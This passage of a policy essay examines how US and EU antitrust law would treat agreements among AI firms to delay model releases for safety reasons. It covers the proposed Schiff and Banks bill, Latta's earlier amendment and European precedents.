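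The five AI firms would be delaying a product that might be dangerous, whereas the carmakers delayed equipment that protected people. But firms that meet to agree on the first kind of delay can also agree on the second. An AI version of the tank deal would be a promise that no member will spend more than a month on safety tests. Members might like that because they could stop worrying that a rival would advertise more thorough testing. A rule that sets only a minimum is easier to defend, so the Commission's 2023 guidelines on environmental and social standards require that members remain free to do more.

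European regulators have even let companies agree to stop selling some products. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to drop their least efficient models, which made up about a tenth of sales. It accepted that the agreement restricted competition, but estimated that the environmental benefits would be more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, who would also save on electricity. The five AI firms could make a similar argument in Europe, though they would struggle to put a figure on the danger they had avoided. They would also face scepticism, judging by the headline of a Law360 report, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, which suggests that the EU's competition chief sees competition as one way to reduce the risk.

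### The Schiff and Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the US Senate on 23 July 2026 to protect real safety agreements without protecting sham ones. Bob Latta and George Whitesides are sponsoring it in the House of Representatives. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay the development or release of AI. Just Security's article supports the bill, but its authors are from the Law Reform Institute, which had advised the sponsors.

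The bill is modeled on a 2015 law on computer security. Companies had been afraid to warn one another about hackers, and in 2014 the antitrust agencies assured them that legitimate warnings were lawful. Many remained nervous, so Congress wrote the protection into a statute 20 months later. But an agreement to delay a product restricts competition far more than sharing a warning does, so the new bill attaches four main conditions to a delay.

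**Exclusive purpose.** The companies must be trying to reduce one of the risks listed in the bill, and only an "insubstantial part" of what they do may have another purpose. The list covers weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, dangerous self-improvement, and theft or misuse by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The five firms could rely on the bill to wait for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not to delay a model because it profiles people by religion or encourages users to trust it too much. Scale tested Nvidia's models for both of those problems. An email celebrating the extra months of sales that a delay gives existing models could be very damaging in court.

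Before the delay begins, the companies must tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk worries them and what they plan to restrict. They don't have to wait for approval. The department must keep the notice secret, so customers and other developers would learn of the delay only if the companies announced it.

**Burden of proof.** A company that relied on the bill would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose, though only to the standard of "more likely than not". The bill therefore gives companies a defence in a lawsuit but doesn't stop anyone from suing them.

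**Injunctions.** The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that broke antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Race models are relevant to the second test. In Gan's simulation, slowing the leader made catastrophe more likely if a follower kept racing. An attorney general who thought the same would happen if China kept racing could try to block an agreement between the leading American firms. A delay by five American followers would be harder to challenge on those grounds, because the leaders would be free to continue.

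The bill also excludes price fixing, dividing up customers and boycotts, but that clause refers only to sharing information. For delays, the bill relies on the exclusive-purpose condition to rule out those practices. It is therefore unclear whether a consortium could expel or cut off a member that released a model too early, because other companies' refusal to deal with that member might look like a boycott or like a necessary part of the delay.

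### Latta's version, and what happened next

Latta had offered an earlier version in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). That version gave companies less certainty.

| | Latta amendment, June 2026 | Schiff and Banks bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it protects** | Exchanging information or help in order to coordinate a delay | Coordinating a delay or signing an agreement to delay |
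| **Who receives notice** | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| **What could end the protection** | Either agency decides that the companies acted in bad faith or unreasonably harmed competition | The companies can't prove their purpose, or the attorney general shows that risks would probably rise |

Under Latta's version, a company could follow the rules and still lose its protection because an agency later changed its mind. It was also less clear that a binding promise qualified. Schiff and Banks used similar wording in their own amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which they offered on 13 July, according to that day's Congressional Record. Their separate bill ten days later expressly covered agreements.

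Congress does not seem to have settled the matter. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-November, however, the Chamber of Commerce's contributors were still arguing about whether companies should get an exemption or new guidance. Most wanted guidance and opposed an exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

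The Trump administration has also been unfriendly to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors, and second-tier firms fear that the leaders' plans would do this. An exemption open to companies of every size, like the one in the Schiff and Banks bill, would answer only part of that complaint. Small firms could make their own agreements, but the leaders could still agree on terms that suited themselves.

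### The two agreements compared

The table assumes that the five firms have a modest combined market share and sell in both the United States and Europe.

| | Training one model together | Delaying separate models until they pass tests |
|---|---|---|
| **American legal test** | Rule of reason | Possibly illegal per se, otherwise the rule of reason |
| **Research venture statutes** | Protect the venture, apart from side agreements it doesn't need | Don't protect limits on members' own products |
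| **Most a plaintiff could recover for a $200 million loss** | $200 million, if the firms notify the agencies | $600 million |
| **European law** | Automatic exemption up to a 25 per cent share | No automatic exemption for a binding delay |
| **If the Schiff and Banks bill passed** | No change | A defence in American courts, if safety was the exclusive purpose |

This difference can affect what a consortium offers its members. A company lawyer could approve the joint training after a fairly routine review, provided the members didn't share prices or force one another to stop competing. The same lawyer would probably advise against agreeing to the delay, even if a court might eventually allow it, because getting a ruling could take years. Antitrust law may be one reason why existing consortia share tools for building AI but don't publicly require members to hold anything back. It is unlikely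 to be the main reason, because Nvidia and Amp could each impose their own safety conditions with much less legal risk, and neither has announced any.

American law favours pooling to speed up over agreeing to slow down most strongly when firms keep their own models, as they do in the Nemotron Coalition. The bias is much weaker for a jointly owned model, since the firms can probably delay it without breaking the law. Members could also share tests, publish minimum standards and let an outside evaluator report the results, as long as each firm decided for itself how to respond. These steps would make careless firms easier to spot but would not stop a member from releasing its own model as soon as it feared falling behind.
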